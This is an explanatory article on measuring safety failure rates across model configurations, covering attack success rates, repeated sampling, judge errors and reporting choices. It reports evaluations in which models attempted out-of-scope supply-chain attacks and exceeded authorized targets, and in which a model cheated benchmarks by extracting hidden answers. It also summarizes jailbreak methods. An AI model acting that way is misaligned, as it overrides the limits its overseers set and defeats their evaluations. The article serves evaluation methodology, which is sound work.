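# Reporting safety failure rates across model configurations: metrics, parameter sweeps, plots and comparisons

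## Failure rates, configurations and sweeps

A safety evaluation gives a language model a set of test requests, labels each result safe or unsafe, and reports the unsafe share as a failure rate. That rate depends on both the model and the rest of the test setup, including the instructions before each request, the amount of reasoning allowed, the software that provides the model's tools, and the person or program that labels the results. Evaluators therefore often run the same tests under several configurations and report a rate for each. Choosing the configurations and comparing their rates is a separate measurement problem, and readers who ignore it can easily misread published rates.

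The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. In September 2026, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that Astra reached the most severe kind of misbehaviour they tracked in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

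Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. The instructions listed which machines were in scope, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The 29% counts only runs in which the model tried, without being asked, to get malicious code into an open-source project outside that scope, whether the simulated maintainer accepted the code or blocked it. Runs in which the model only created a fake identity did not count, even though that step already had effects outside the scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figures as 29.2% and 6.3% and reports that the model was tested before its public release. It also describes the model as having "completed" an attack in these runs, which is slightly stronger than what the institute counted.

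The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate filters meant to block this sort of activity before it starts. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped much of what they saw. They set the model's reasoning effort to the maximum and capped each run at 200 turns. Some runs hit that limit while the model was still stuck on an earlier step, so a longer limit might have raised the rate. Other language models simulated every tool, so the model could not reach any real system. Most runs began with a prewritten summary of failed attempts, as if the model had already worked on the problem for hours. From 100 generated scenarios, the team set aside the ten that had most often drawn out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. They ran each scenario five times. The team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios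 than the other two models.

Small changes to these conditions change the failure rate substantially. On the ten set-aside scenarios, Astra reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count dropped to 4 of 49 (about 8%). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, reports results from an earlier version of the test: 60 of 499 runs (12%), and 2 of 500 (0.4%) with the scope spelled out. Between the two versions, the institute made the simulation more realistic, and the card describes the counted behaviour more loosely, so the rise from 12% to 29% is not evidence that Astra got worse. The five percentages for Astra range from 0.4% to 52%, and all of them could be correct.

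### The vocabulary of a test

A request is one test item given to the model, which can be a question, a goal, or a whole scenario like the institute's. A response is the model's output from one attempt at that request. This is a piece of text for a chatbot, and an entire run for an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps. The evaluator labels the agent's run as a whole. When the requests are adversarial, meaning written to elicit unsafe behaviour, papers usually call the failure rate an attack success rate.

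The judge decides which responses are unsafe. It can be a person, a fixed rule, or another language model working from written criteria. Souly and colleagues used language models as judges, revised their instructions and checked them against human review, and later sorted the runs into stages manually. A stricter judge can produce a higher failure rate from the same responses, so the judge is one of the test's settings even though it doesn't change the model.

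Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and the software draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1, the first word of a reply to a harmful request is nine times as likely to begin a refusal as to begin compliance. Lowering *T* to 0.3 raises those odds to the power 1/0.3, which makes them about 1,500 to 1, so the reply almost never starts off unsafe. If the unsafe opening was the more likely one, a low temperature makes it nearly certain. A lower temperature therefore makes a model more consistent on each request, but whether it also makes the model safer over a whole set of requests has to be measured.

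The random seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random generator behind those draws. With everything else equal, the same seed should reproduce the same text, and a new seed gives a new draw. (AISI's team calls its scenario descriptions "seeds" as well. These are requests, and have nothing to do with random seeds.)

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how much temperature and random seed matter on four fairly small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. It varied temperature, used five seeds and no system prompt, and collected 70,080 responses. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some responses and compliance in others. An average of 19.4% of prompts flipped between seeds at temperature 1.0, and 7.8% still did at temperature 0. The second figure is odd because at temperature 0 the software simply takes the top-scoring token, so the seed should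 make no difference. A Claude model used as a judge ran at temperature 1.0, which may account for some of the flips, but either way it would be rash to assume that temperature 0 guarantees repeatable verdicts.

A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before whatever the user types. OpenAI's models also take a "developer message", which serves much the same purpose. In one of the institute's published starting states, this message told the model that it was competing in a hacking contest and should try other methods if the first one failed. Souly and colleagues checked whether the prompts had encouraged the attacks, using language-model graders and their own reading of the transcripts, and concluded that the prompts had not.

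Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning budget limits how much they can write. OpenAI offers this budget as levels of "reasoning effort". The institute's figures and many of the comparisons in OpenAI's card come from the top level, so they do not cover Astra at lower levels.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It passes tool results back, determines when a run ends, and replies to the model's questions when there is no human to answer. In the institute's test, on the ten set-aside scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action at least once in 82% of runs. The scaffold always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and Souly and colleagues found that in 44% of runs the model treated this as permission. That reply is a standard default that nobody wrote with permissions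 in mind. A scaffold that answered "no" might well have produced a different failure rate from the same model.

A configuration is one complete choice of values for all these settings. A parameter sweep, or sweep, means running the same tests under a planned set of configurations. A single wrong value can make a published score wrong. For example, nineteen days after the card came out, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because the original runs were misconfigured.

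### Who reads the rates

A developer building on somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, but can rewrite the system prompt, lower the temperature, or pay for more reasoning. A sweep can show which of these changes is worth making. In one very small sweep, OpenAI tested agents on office tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. The case for using the policy on tasks like these is clear for Sol but much weaker for Astra, at least on the overall rate.

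A release reviewer decides whether a model may be released or whether staff may start using it. OpenAI's card describes alignment evaluations that can block a model before internal use. The reviewer needs to know how closely the tested configuration matches the one that will run. AISI measured its 29% with the classifiers, one of the model's main protections, turned off. That is the right number for a reviewer who worries that the classifiers might fail or be bypassed, but assessing the product as shipped requires another run with them on.

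Outside readers have the hardest job because they have only the published numbers and usually want to compare models. For example, a customer who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what it has been authorized to do can find four different figures. AISI's supply-chain test gives 6%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Sol attempted an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action in 12.6% of runs in a different set of AISI cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said on its launch page for Astra that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. The system card gives 55.4% for a test that placed a tempting but unauthorized target beside some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark.

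Even the order of the two models depends on the test. In that last one, OpenAI recorded no attacks by Astra on the planted target, so Astra looks far safer than Sol, but in AISI's test it looks several times worse. Both tests ran without cyber safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, so neither setting explains the reversal. However, they used different tasks and counted different actions as failures. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

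### The running example

Real sweeps come with so many moving parts that it helps to have a small one with round numbers. The following example is invented.

A company's safety team has written 200 harmful requests that the company's general-purpose assistant should refuse. The team varies three settings: the system prompt (old or new), the temperature (1.0 or 0.3) and reasoning (off or on). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. The team collects 5 responses to each request under every configuration, for a total of 1,000 responses per configuration and 8,000 in the whole sweep. The model, the requests and the judge stay the same.

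Unsafe responses per 1,000 in the invented sweep:

| System prompt | Temperature | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0 | 80 (8.0%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| New | 1.0 | 70 (7.0%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Old | 0.3 | 75 (7.5%) | 24 (2.4%) |
| New | 0.3 | 65 (6.5%) | 20 (2.0%) |

Each count is for one configuration. In the top row, the model ran with the old prompt, temperature 1.0 and reasoning off, and the judge labelled 80 of its 1,000 responses unsafe. Those 80 could come from 80 requests that each failed once, or from 16 requests that failed all five times. Which of these the team should care about depends on what the rate is meant to measure.

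The team announces that "the new prompt cut failures from 8% to 2%", but the two figures in its table come from configurations that also differ in temperature and reasoning. The 8% was measured with the old prompt at temperature 1.0 with reasoning off, and the 2% with the new prompt at temperature 0.3 with reasoning on.

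## Deciding what the failure rate counts

The team in the invented example has to say what its 8% and 2% are percentages of before it can argue about which setting made the difference. An estimand is the exact quantity somebody wants to know, and a measured rate is an estimate of it. For the team's table, the estimand is roughly the probability that this model, under one configuration, answers a single request of the kind the 200 represent with a response this judge would call unsafe. Changing any part of that definition changes the quantity, often by a lot.

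Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of failure rates is a comparison of estimands, the quantities that the rates estimate. As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. They think this kind of mistake is quite common in adversarial testing.

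### Responses, requests and runs

The team counted responses, and 80 of the 1,000 were unsafe, a failure rate of 8%. It could instead have counted requests, treating a request as failed if any of its five responses was unsafe. The rate would still be 8% (16 of 200) if 16 requests had failed every time, but 40% (80 of 200) if 80 requests had failed once each. Without a unit, "an 8% failure rate" could describe either case.

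Papers on adversarial testing usually count requests. Their "attack success rate" is normally the share of goals that an attacker reached, though, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the term sounds like the share of attacks that work. Papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal, so a tester can raise the rate just by allowing more tries.

If the failure rate counts whole agent runs, a run with one forbidden action counts the same as a run with ten. This is reasonable if a single forbidden action is unacceptable. Counting actions instead would give long runs more weight than short ones.

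The failure rate can also depend on how the evaluator averages. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a "prompt-balanced" rate, which is the average of the failure rates of 90 individual requests, with 9,000 responses per model. When every request gets the same number of responses, this equals the plain share of unsafe responses. When some requests get extra tries, the plain share gives those requests more weight.

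### One attempt or many

Suppose a request fails with probability *p* each time somebody sends it, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt passes safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts in a row do is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The any-of-*k* rate of a test set is the average of this quantity over its requests. The one-shot rate is the any-of-*k* rate with *k* = 1.

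If *p* = 2% for every request, 9.6% of requests fail at least once within 5 attempts and 86.7% within 100. But a one-shot rate of 2% can also come from a set in which 2% of requests always fail and the rest never do, and then the rate stays at 2% no matter how many attempts each request gets. The four invented test sets below all have the same one-shot rate.

| How failures spread over requests | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
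|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 2% of the time | 2% | 9.6% | 86.7% |
| Half fail 4% of the time, half never | 2% | 9.2% | 49.2% |
| A tenth fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 2% always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Putting the average *p* into the formula gives the first row, which is the highest any-of-*k* rate possible for that average. The true rate is lower if *p* differs between requests, so the average one-shot rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

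The right *k* depends on which users the evaluator is worried about. The one-shot rate describes the risk from somebody who asks a dangerous question once, perhaps without realising it is dangerous, while something closer to any-of-1,000 describes the risk from a determined attacker with a script. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends multiple attempts when evaluating agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to take over somebody else's agent. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

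An evaluator who collects *n* responses per request can calculate the any-of-*k* rate for every *k* up to *n*. If one of five responses is unsafe, 4 of the 10 possible pairs contain it, so that request contributes 0.4 to the any-of-2 rate. In general, a request with *c* unsafe responses contributes 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C counts the ways to choose *k* items. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take this formula from research on code generation and note that it cannot give the rate for any *k* greater than *n*.

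Testers often save money by abandoning a request once it has failed. This distorts the plain share of unsafe responses, but not the any-of-*k* rate, which depends only on whether a request fails at least once. Suppose the team's 8% comes from 16 requests that always fail. Early stopping then leaves 16 unsafe responses out of 936, or 1.7%. If it comes instead from 80 requests that fail once each, at a random point in their five tries, testing stops at the third try on average, which leaves 80 unsafe responses out of about 840, or 9.5%. The true one-shot rate is 8% in both cases. A paper that stops early should therefore report the any-of-*k* rate, or keep at least the first response to every request and calculate the one-shot rate from those.

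### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, scored 0.89, while an established method, GCG, scored 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

For GCG, the study generated one response per request under a single fixed configuration. For Generation Exploitation, it drew 8 responses under each of 49 decoding configurations (choices of temperature and related sampling settings), or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge labelled only that one. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to an any-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. A request that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing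 at least once in 392 tries, so almost any method would score high on an any-of-392 measure.

The original study's data couldn't show how much of the gap came from the extra attempts, so Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 configurations, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. This time they drew 49 responses to each request under each configuration, so they could compare one attempt with 49 while keeping the configuration fixed.

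For the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 across configurations, except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose clearly as sampling became more random. Histograms of each request's failure probability show why. At low temperatures, a request tends to fail nearly always or nearly never, much like the last row of the table above. As the temperature rises, many requests that used to fail become less likely to, while others go from practically zero to a small probability of failing. The average barely changes, but far more requests have some chance of failing, and 49 attempts are often enough to produce a failure.

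This contradicts part of Huang and colleagues' claim that certain decoding settings make the model more vulnerable. The settings mostly made its failures less predictable, and taking the worst of many responses turned that unpredictability into a higher failure rate. The finding isn't universal, since the one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature in the smaller 7B chat model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports broadly stable rates across temperatures for three models and a falling rate for a fourth, GPT-OSS 20B.

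Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries each but the unmodified requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, the model failed at least once on 83% of them. The best attack in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an attack method is hard to credit with much if repeating the unmodified requests does nearly as well. Any study that reports an any-of-*k* rate for an attack should report the same rate for the unmodified requests.

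The same label can refer to different rates in different papers. In some, "Top-1" means the share of requests on which at least one attack works, and in others it means the success rate of the single best attack over all requests. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%. The same ambiguity arises in a sweep, where the share of requests that fail under at least one configuration (union coverage) can be far higher than the failure rate of the worst configuration.

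Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing for the claim being made. To check this, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which population of requests the test set represents, and how the tests were run, including the number of attempts. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 fails this condition, and a larger sample would not fix it.

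The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its estimand. The judge's errors can break this condition, and so can the choice of requests. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two, so a high failure rate in that category is very weak evidence about safety.

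The team's 8% and 2% meet the first condition better than many published pairs do, because both are one-shot rates on the same requests with the same judge. Three settings differ between them, so the cause of the difference is unclear, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Measuring an any-of-1,000 rate directly requires collecting and judging up to 1,000 responses per request. Estimating it from 100 responses, by putting each request's observed failure rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000, can miss requests that rarely fail. A request that fails on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 100, in which case the formula gives an estimate of 0%. Its actual chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts is about 86%.

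Feng and colleagues avoid this with a method called SABER, which estimates how failure probabilities spread over the whole set of requests and doesn't take any single request's count at face value. They assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and choose the values that best fit the observed counts. For large *N*, the share of requests that have never failed then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). Starting from a measured any-of-*n* rate, the prediction is

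any-of-*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

Say 60% of requests fail within 100 attempts. If α is 0.5, the formula predicts 87% within 1,000. If α is 0.2, which means that more of the requests crowd close to zero, it predicts 75%. (These figures are invented.)

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges, using 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true rates. From 100 attempts, SABER's predictions of the any-of-1,000 rate were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the shortcut predicted 77.2%. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but better by the 15th.

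These good results depend on assumptions that a new test may not satisfy. The attempts must be independent, with a fixed failure probability for each request, so the model does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal. The Beta curve passed a goodness-of-fit check in 9 of the 12 combinations. It also gives every request some chance of failing, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues offer a version for that case that includes a share of requests that never fail. The remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models.

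*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for successes, where the any-of-*k* rate is called pass@*k*. It checks predictions from small samples against 10,000 held-back samples per problem. For any such method, a check at a larger number of attempts, even on a few requests, is better evidence that the method works than a good fit at the small number.

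A deployed model receives many new requests, and the worst of them may be unlike anything in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test request produces the bad behaviour, then convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

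Forecasts of misuse from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes in that experiment. A factor of ten is coarse, but it still lets a developer tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. A simpler baseline, which fitted one curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

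Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be computed from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Real unsafe answers can be worded in many ways, but a smaller test that sampled responses also gave good forecasts. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the deployed ones and that attackers don't adapt. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual request can shift the forecast considerably.

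Some failures are so rare that a tester can expect only one unsafe response in every 100,000 collected. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rates down to about that level using around 1,000 labelled responses and a scan that needs no labelling. They use the changes that safety training made to the model's token probabilities to make failures artificially common, measure the failure rate under those conditions, and extrapolate back to the original rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial responses that seem likely to end in a failure, based on the model's internal activity. Both methods need a level of access to the model's internals that outside testers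 rarely get. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring such methods with separate penalties for underestimates, which can hide a real failure, and overestimates, which cause false alarms.

### Thresholds, severity and categories

A response to a harmful request can refuse, give a vague outline, give working instructions with a warning, or comply fully, so evaluators have to decide which of these count as failures. Feng and colleagues used two judges with different written rules. Under one judge's rules, a response with caveats counts as a failure if it satisfies the request, but harmful text that doesn't satisfy the request does not. With the same attack method on Llama-3.1-8B, the any-of-1,000 rate was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. The judges also used different models to label responses, so the written rules may not explain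 the whole gap.

The threshold for failure matters more when the rate is used to forecast incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies the failure rate under each definition of failure by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. If a strict definition gives a rate of 0.1% and a lenient one gives 0.01%, the forecast for ten million queries is 10,000 incidents or 1,000. This calculation makes sense only for queries like those in the test. Applying a failure rate measured on harmful requests to all of a company's traffic would greatly overestimate the number of incidents.

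A threshold can also apply to a whole request. Jones and colleagues define a "behavior frequency", which counts a request only if its failure probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. This suits an evaluator who wants to find requests on which the model fails routinely and isn't concerned about occasional failures.

Severity grades keep information that a single threshold loses. Suppose that in the invented sweep, with the old prompt at temperature 1.0, 5 of the 80 unsafe responses were severe with reasoning off, and 10 of the 30 were severe with reasoning on. Reasoning would then have cut the failure rate by more than half but doubled the number of severe failures. Giving each grade points and averaging them would hide this, because the result depends on how many mild failures the team considers equal to one severe failure. Reporting the share of responses at or above each grade is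 usually better.

People also tend to choose the weight of each harm category by accident. Suppose 150 of the team's 200 requests concern fraud and 50 concern weapons, and that under the first configuration the model fails on 4% of responses about fraud and 20% of those about weapons. Weighting by the number of requests gives the 8% in the table, while weighting the two categories equally gives 12%. If 99% of the harmful requests from real users were about fraud and the rest about weapons, weighting by use would give 4.2%. The 8% figure is the hardest to defend because it depends on how many requests somebody happened to write for each category. Equal weights are at least a deliberate choice, and weights from real traffic are suitable for forecasting incidents.

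None of this shows that the model is "worse at weapons than fraud". Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nobody calibrates difficulty across categories, so the requests in one may be much harder than those in another. A comparison between categories is meaningful when both sets of requests come from real use, and it then describes the model's behaviour in that use. CAISI recommends looking at results for individual tasks alongside the aggregate, which avoids relying on any one weighting of the tasks.

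### Refusals, crashes and cheating

Some responses fit neither the "safe" nor the "unsafe" label. The model may use up its reasoning budget before it answers, the scaffold may crash, or the judge may return something the software can't read. Many evaluation scripts handle these cases with a default that nobody consciously chose, and a default of "safe" is especially tempting because there is no unsafe text to find.

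Suppose that, with the old prompt, temperature 1.0 and reasoning on, 100 of the team's 1,000 responses came back empty. Counting them as safe gives the 3.0% in the table. Leaving them out gives 30 failures in 900 responses, or 3.3%. Counting them as unsafe gives 13%, which is higher than the 8% without reasoning. The last rule is too harsh to use as a best guess, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the empty responses.

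The error can also go the other way. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that Huang and colleagues' judge labelled some responses containing only special tokens as successful attacks, so the researchers filtered those out.

A capability test from June 2026 shows how much such a rule can affect a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines a 50% time horizon as the estimated time that people need for tasks the model succeeds at 50% of the time. It isn't how long the model can keep running.

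Sol often cheated. METR uses that word for exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and it got three very different results depending on what it did with those attempts:

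| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. Even after METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so a sweep over system prompts could also change the number of exclusions.

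In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe similar problems in tests run by CAISI, a US government body. On 40 tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, CAISI found cases in which a model solved a task by finding a solution online: three for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for the other models. The numbers are small, but any rule about how to count these cases would affect only the results for GPT-5 and o3.

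The safest procedure is to set the rule for crashed runs and unreadable verdicts before looking at the results, and to apply it to every configuration. Evaluators can repeat a run that crashed because a server went down, but a crash that the model caused is part of its behaviour, and repeating that run until it finishes would select for good behaviour. If a verdict is unreadable, evaluators should get another one rather than count the run as "safe". Whatever the rule, readers need the number of affected runs in each configuration, because excluding 100 runs from one and none from another can by itself produce a difference in failure rates.

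Ordinary refusals are valid results and belong in the denominator. On a harmful request, a refusal counts as safe. For an agent, refusing to start is a different outcome from finishing the task within the rules, though neither adds to the failure count. The same is true of running out of turns before the agent could misbehave, as may have happened in some of the AISI runs described earlier.

### Rates for usefulness and wrongful refusal

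A model has a failure rate of zero if it returns an empty string to every prompt, refuses every request, or runs in a broken scaffold. A low failure rate is good news only if the model still does its job, which the failure rate does not measure.

OpenAI describes the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as resilient against determined misuse "without broadly limiting legitimate work". Those are two claims, and an evaluator needs a separate measurement for each. The failure rate tests the first, and the wrongful refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, tests the second. The test set for the second preferably includes some requests that resemble harmful ones on the surface, such as a question about how to recognise a fraudulent email. A third rate, the share of ordinary tasks completed correctly, identifies a model that never refuses but answers with nonsense. All three rates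 have to come from the same configurations, since a system prompt that reduces failures may well do so by making the model refuse more harmless requests.

Suppose the team adds 200 harmless requests to its sweep, again with five responses each, and finds that the new prompt raises wrongful refusals from 3% to 9% at temperature 1.0 with reasoning off. In the same configuration, the prompt reduced the failure rate on harmful requests from 8.0% to 7.0%. If one in every thousand requests from real users is harmful, then for every million requests the new prompt prevents about 10 unsafe responses and causes about 60,000 wrongful refusals. That could still be justified if the 10 unsafe responses were severe enough, but the team could not have made this comparison from its original table.

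## Measuring the errors of the judge

Every count in the team's table is the number of responses that the judge labelled unsafe, but the judge misses some unsafe responses and labels some safe ones unsafe. Two measures from medical testing describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. Measuring either one requires a standard for what really is unsafe, which in practice comes from careful human reviewers who apply the team's written definition of failure.

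### Correcting an observed rate

Call the true failure rate θ. Unsafe responses make up a share θ of the total, and the judge catches a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Safe responses make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

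Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for rates calculated from language models' labels.

If the judge in the invented sweep has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rates are (0.080 − 0.010)/0.89, or 7.9%, for the observed 8.0% and (0.020 − 0.010)/0.89, or 1.1%, for the observed 2.0%. The higher rate is then about seven times the lower one, instead of four times.

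The lower rate changes more because false alarms make up more of it. The judge wrongly flags 9 or 10 of the 1,000 responses under each configuration. In the first, these false alarms are a small part of the 80 flags, and the judge also misses about 8 failures, which nearly cancels them out. In the second, they are half of the 20 flags.

The sevenfold figure is fragile, though. Small changes in the false alarm rate move it a lot, while the difference between the two rates hardly changes:

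| Safe responses wrongly flagged | Observed 8.0% becomes | Observed 2.0% becomes | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 5 | 6.7 points |
| 1.0% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 7 | 6.7 points |
| 1.5% | 7.3% | 0.6% | 13 | 6.8 points |

Few teams know their judge's specificity to within half a percentage point, so it is much safer to claim that failures fell by about 6.7 points than that they fell sevenfold.

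Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when θ is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low when θ is above it. With the team's judge the crossing point is 9.1%, so all eight rates in the table are slightly too high. If the observed rate is lower than the false alarm rate, the correction gives a negative number. This can happen by chance or because the specificity estimate is wrong, and it is sensible to report zero with an upper limit.

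### When the judge errs more on one configuration

Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both configurations assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is unsafe. But a new system prompt or a larger reasoning budget also changes the length and wording of responses, which can affect the judge's errors.

At temperature 1.0 with reasoning off, the team observed failure rates of 8.0% with the old prompt and 7.0% with the new one. Suppose the true rate is 7.9% under both, but the new prompt makes the model open its replies with a polite warning, so the judge misclassifies more of the unsafe ones as refusals. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 77%, the observed rate falls to 7.0%. The new prompt then seems to have prevented an eighth of the failures, though the judge is just missing more of them.

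The judge's overall accuracy would barely show this, falling only from 98.3% to 97.3%, because most responses are safe and the judge still labels those correctly. A judge that called every response safe would be 92% accurate on a model that fails 8% of the time, but it would never catch a failure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about a judge that accepts most answers and looks accurate because most are correct.

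Even if a judge is equally accurate on two systems, it can make equal failure rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. Those rates follow if the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on the first system, and 76% and 84% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that error on other models.

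Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them saves money on human labels. Lee and colleagues show that this works when only the true failure rate differs between the labelled sample and the new data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can give badly wrong results when the error rates differ too. Fiedler tested it on judging whether answers to exam questions were correct, where the truth is known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3, which excluded zero.

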